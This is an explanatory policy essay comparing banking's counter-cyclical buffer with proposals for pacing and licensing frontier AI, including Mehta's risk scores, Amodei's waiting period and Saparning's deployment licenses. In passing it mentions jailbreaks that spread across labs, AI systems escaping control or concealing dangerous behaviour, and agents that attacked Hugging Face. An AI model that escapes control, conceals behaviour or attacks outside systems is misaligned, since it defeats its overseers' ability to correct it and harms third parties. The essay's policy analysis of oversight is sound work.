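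Shared faults are harder to notice. Suppose five companies sell AI agents to power utilities, and each agent has a 1 percent chance a year of shutting down its customers' equipment. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in ten billion. If all five agents depend on the same faulty piece of software, the chance is one in 100. Each company would estimate its own risk at 1 percent in both cases.

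In Mehta's example, someone discovers a jailbreak against one company's agents, and it works on similar agents elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. AI companies may share base models, training data, cloud providers and software tools. They may also share tests, and so could all miss the same danger.

### How banks build up capital in a boom

Banking had a similar problem before the financial crisis. In a boom, borrowers repay on time and each bank's loans look safe. When the boom ends, many banks lose money at the same time, and they protect their capital by lending less, which makes the downturn worse. The Basel Committee responded with the counter-cyclical buffer, extra capital that banks have to build up while credit is growing fast and can use when they lose money.

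Regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide for setting the buffer. They add up what households and companies owe, divide it by the country's annual output, and subtract the long-run trend of that ratio. Under the Basel formula, the buffer is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets if the gap is 10 or more. Between those points, the buffer is 2.5 × (gap − 2)/8 percent. If debt is 156 percent of output and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25 percent. A bank with $80 billion in risk-weighted assets would need another $1 billion of capital.

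National regulators have to take the gap into account and explain their decision publicly, but they can choose a different rate from the one the formula gives. Mehta calls this "guided discretion".

The Basel Committee chose the gap because economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that it warned of banking crises better than the other single indicators they tested. But Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in 2011 that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself. The revisions came mainly from the trend rather than the debt figures, because the trend's estimated path changes once later years are included. Regulators have to decide before the data for those years are available.

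A past boom can also distort the trend for years. After the financial crisis, British debt fell well below a trend that the boom had pushed up, so the formula gave a buffer of zero. British regulators raised the buffer to 1 percent anyway. They cut it to zero when the pandemic began in March 2020, and the Bank of England estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending. If they had followed the formula, they would have had no buffer to release. Government loan guarantees supported lending at the same time, so the cut's own effect is hard to measure. The Federal Reserve had the same power but had never raised its buffer above zero.

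Several countries have since decided to keep some buffer in normal times instead of waiting for the gap to widen. The most useful lesson for AI seems to be that a scheme needs some protection that doesn't depend on an industry-wide indicator, because the indicator can be wrong for years.

### Mehta's scores for AI inside laboratories

Mehta's July 2026 proposal adapts the buffer to AI systems that companies use for their own research, testing and production. These are often a company's most capable systems, but most regulation takes effect only when a company releases a product.

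In the first part of the proposal, company staff and outside testers report to a government clearinghouse when they find dangerous abilities, signs that a system is escaping control, security breaches or faults in training. The clearinghouse passes each report to a group of specialists who already have a response plan. In the second part, three scores determine how tightly a company has to restrict each system.

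Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a system could do if it misbehaved. It equals C × A × R, where C is the computing power used in training, A is the system's autonomy and R is its reach. Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry.

Cumulative red-team hours are the time experts have spent attacking the system, weighted for the experts' independence and access. The alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the system behaves safely under attack, in unfamiliar conditions and during long tasks.

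Mehta scores an invented research agent, Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one company. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has broad access to tools, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, higher than an isolated system's, because the agent can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. Its score is therefore 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier.

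But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the upper ends of both ranges, which gives a score of about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts Model X in the strictest tier. This gives companies a reason to disclose more, but full disclosure of the agent's tools wouldn't be enough to move Model X out of that tier. Even with autonomy fixed at 0.70, a reach of 0.25 would give a score of 5.25 × 10²⁵, so the company would also have to narrow the estimate of reach.

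The testing score comes from three groups:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000, so Model X is 412 short. The company's own team would need another 1,373 hours to make up the difference, while the national institute could do it in 412 if it had full access. This gives the company a good incentive to let outsiders in. However, a company in the example could still reach 1,000 with about 3,300 hours of its own testing and no outsiders. A separate minimum for independent hours would prevent this.

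Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75, because it refuses dangerous requests reliably in short tests but less reliably during long tasks. The company therefore has to isolate the agent from most of its network, block it from writing to the product pipeline until an independent audit, freeze the number of users and tools it has, and pay for an independent evaluation. Mehta doesn't give a formula that turns the three scores into these controls, so two officials could reach different decisions from the same scores.

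### Slow averages and immediate triggers

Mehta sets the ordinary requirements from averages over a recent period of a few weeks to a few quarters. Companies then have less to gain from improving a score on a single day, and less reason to rush a model out just before a rule tightens. But averages respond slowly. If an industry score stays at 100 for five months and then jumps to 200, its six-month average is only 117 after one month at the new level, and takes three months to reach 150. Mehta therefore adds immediate triggers, so that a dangerous test result can tighten controls without waiting for the average.

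Some proposed triggers depend on results from more than one laboratory. One would fire if the same kind of jailbreak worked on models from two or more laboratories within a reporting period, and another would fire if several laboratories crossed a danger threshold at about the same time. The first would probably fire constantly unless it covered only serious harms, because attackers often find jailbreaks that work on several models.

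The equivalent of the credit gap is a capability surge index, which tracks how fast the leading companies' combined compute-at-risk is growing, how much AI agents are improving on tests, and which danger thresholds models have crossed. Officials would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose how much to tighten.

Relative scales don't capture growth that the companies share. Suppose the industry's most widely used model has 100 million users and another has 15 million, which gives the second a reach of 0.15. If both double their users, the second model's reach is still 0.15 and the combined score doesn't change, even though twice as many people now depend on the models. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, which makes sense for comparing companies, but an index of risk across the industry should count users and permissions in absolute terms.

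### Where the banking comparison fails

Mehta names three differences between AI and banking besides the lack of a balance sheet to check. A bank's trading partners charge it more when it looks risky, but no market continuously prices the danger of a laboratory's internal systems. AI advances over weeks or quarters, which gives officials less time to think than a credit cycle does. If the buffers fail, a central bank can lend to troubled banks, but nobody has a comparable remedy for an AI system that has spread out of control.

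The rules also loosen at different times. Bank regulators release the buffer in bad times so that banks can use the capital to cover losses, but an AI company can't use red-team hours to undo a leak. Mehta would instead relax controls when progress slows, partly because rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government. But models keep the abilities they gained during a surge, so a slowdown justifies relaxing controls only if safeguards have caught up.

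Mehta also acknowledges that critics could call the scores estimates built on other estimates, which might give false assurance. Mehta replies that officials should treat the scores as measurements to test and correct in a pilot. That is fair as long as nobody uses a good score to justify loosening an existing safeguard before the pilot ends.

### Amodei's plan

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a law to slow AI development without stopping it. According to *AI*, a newsletter article on the plan (Parekh, 2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, and accept testing by the government or by licensed outsiders.

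The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic had proposed a narrower power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

The most novel part of the plan would make a company with a much more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Companies already use AI to help build better AI, and Amodei worries that models could eventually design their successors with no human involved.

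The wait applies to models much stronger than earlier ones and ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. Other parts of the plan do depend on safety. The power to block a model rests on a judgment of its risk, and Amodei would also block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. These rules work mainly as gates. The requirement that companies disclose serious incidents comes closest to measured performance, because those reports could supply the data for a trigger. A legislature could, for instance, extend the wait by 30 days for every serious incident that a company had not yet explained.

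An advantage of a fixed wait over the credit gap is that it becomes stricter as progress speeds up, without anyone having to measure the acceleration or decide how to respond. If a company trains a new model every 120 days and waits 75 days before using it for research, the newest model contributes for 45 days, or 38 percent of the time. If the company speeds up to a model every 60 days, the next model arrives before the wait ends, so the newest model never contributes.

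The weak point is deciding which models are "significantly" better. A company could divide one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none of them starts the clock. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes that the wait would cover every incremental improvement from January 2027, and calls that assumption generous. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its model gives these median delays:

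| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the wait would give safety research some extra time without changing the overall course.

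Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during the two weeks. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately improving the next one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Häggström supposes that extremely powerful AI might arrive six model generations after rapid self-improvement starts, in which case six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

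Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Parekh. This restriction depends on how well a safeguard performs, but the company decides what counts as good enough.

### Whether to slow down by measured safety or by a fixed limit

Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki in which each company would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a particular milestone. Because the promise would be voluntary, a company that fell behind on monitoring would have to hold itself back while its rivals continued.

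In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety arguments at all for now, because nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make disputed judgments under heavy commercial pressure and would probably approve dangerous models, which could then carry official endorsement. Westover adds that a company can cause harm without deploying anything, for example if thieves steal its research, and that waiting until a model is clearly dangerous leaves too little time to stop.

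The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Parekh reports that Amodei considered such a cap in September but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. A cap would apply equally to careful and careless companies.

The choice between fixed limits and limits tied to measured safety depends on how well safety can be measured. Where measurement works, as it does for taxi crashes, a fixed limit ignores useful information and gives companies no credit for improvement. Measurement is much less reliable for models that might conceal dangerous behavior, and a crude cap or waiting period at least doesn't depend on it. A sensible law would start with fixed limits and let companies earn exceptions as the tests become more trustworthy.

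California may soon consider a bill that would set fixed limits. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in December. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier research and require them to wait before using a new model to automate that research. The wait would restart each time the model's weights change, so splitting an improvement into small updates would prolong it.

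### The charge of regulatory capture

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Sacks objects that a cutoff of 10²⁵ training operations would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

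The concern about costs is reasonable. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of a $10 billion research budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. EconoTimes puts the cutoff at about a hundredth of the compute that leading models need. But Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has warned that even a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models. A spending threshold is a better way to exempt small companies. The California bill applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. For a company spending $1 billion, the same $20 million would be 2 percent of its research budget.

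Other parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the charge well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits, whereas a company seeking shelter from state laws and lawsuits would want the opposite. The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, because it has the strongest new models to hold back.

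Companies could capture even a well-intentioned regulator later, when they argue over what the tests should cover and who gets a license to run them. Mehta suggests a waiting period before officials can take jobs at AI companies, public records of private meetings, and enough technical staff for regulators to check companies' claims themselves. Mehta also considers the risk that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes. The proposed protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, court review, and an expiry date that ends the scheme unless legislators renew it.

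### A revocable license for each deployment

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes licensing each use of an AI system separately, so that a hospital could check whether it may use a particular scan reader for a particular purpose. Each license would be a digital certificate with an expiry date. Regulators could suspend it after a serious incident, a major change to the system or a fall in its scores. Insurers would refuse to cover unlicensed systems, which would put pressure on operators even where regulators had few inspectors.

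The proposal is called an authorization score, but it produces five, each from 0 to 100. They cover risk, alignment with the intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of records. For high-risk uses, every score has to reach its threshold. Two hypothetical hospital systems show why, if a higher score always means a safer system and each threshold is 75:

| | Risk | Alignment | Third parties | Control | Records | Average |
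|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 92 | 90 | 88 | 45 | 95 | 82 |
| Second system | 78 | 80 | 77 | 79 | 76 | 78 |

The first system has the better average, so it would pass and rank above the second on a single combined score, even though staff can't reliably shut it down. Saparning's rule rejects it. But the proposal allows weighted totals for low-risk administrative uses, where the same problem could return. Processing benefit claims, for example, might look like routine administration, but a faulty system could leave thousands of people without money.

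Five scores can also hide problems. A driverless car could score 90 for risk on average and still be dangerous in construction zones, so the license should also restrict where it may operate. Requiring a system to pass on every score makes mistaken rejections more likely. If a good system has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 59 percent chance of passing them all.

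Saparning defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm, and the third-party score as the size of the effects on others, yet it requires both to be at or above their thresholds. Read literally, the rule would reject a system for having too little risk or too little effect on others. Both scales must be reversed before anyone could use the definitions.

Saparning relies on digital fingerprints to show whether anyone has altered the evidence behind a license. The fingerprints can reveal a change made after an auditor signed the file, but a log that was false from the beginning would still have a valid fingerprint.

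Separate licenses also don't solve the problem of shared faults. If 200 hospitals use the same scan reader, each could hold a valid license while one bad update threatened all of them. A public register of licenses would at least let a regulator see how many hospitals depended on one model. The regulator would also need a plan for suspending that model, because withdrawing 200 licenses in a day could leave patients waiting for scans.

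The license issuer could itself become a source of capture. Saparning describes certification as a strategic advantage that would bring "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents", meaning profits from controlling something everyone needs. A public body should own the standard, and several independent assessors should be able to apply it.

### Which proposals anyone has tried

| Proposal | What a restriction depends on | Use so far |
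|---|---|---|
| Counter-cyclical buffer | Regulators' judgment, guided by the credit gap | In banking since 2016 |
| Mehta's scores | Potential reach, testing and robustness | None |
| Amodei's waiting period | A large gain in capability, then time | A 14-day voluntary version at Anthropic |
| Amodei's power to block training | A judgment of risk | None under the proposed law |
| Saparning's license | Five scores and later incidents | None |

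Anthropic announced its 14-day wait on November 30, 2026, so there are no results yet. Saparning hopes insurers will begin requiring licenses in 2026 or 2027, but this is a rollout plan, not a trial.

Mehta proposes exercises in which officials and companies respond to a simulated theft, a corrupted training system or a sudden advance at several laboratories. Observers would measure how long people took to understand the problem and act, then compare that with how they respond today. Researchers could also test the scores on past events, for example by calculating what OpenAI's internal systems would have scored in June 2026, the month before its agents attacked Hugging Face. They would also need to score systems that caused no trouble, since a score that rated every system as dangerous would have given no useful warning.
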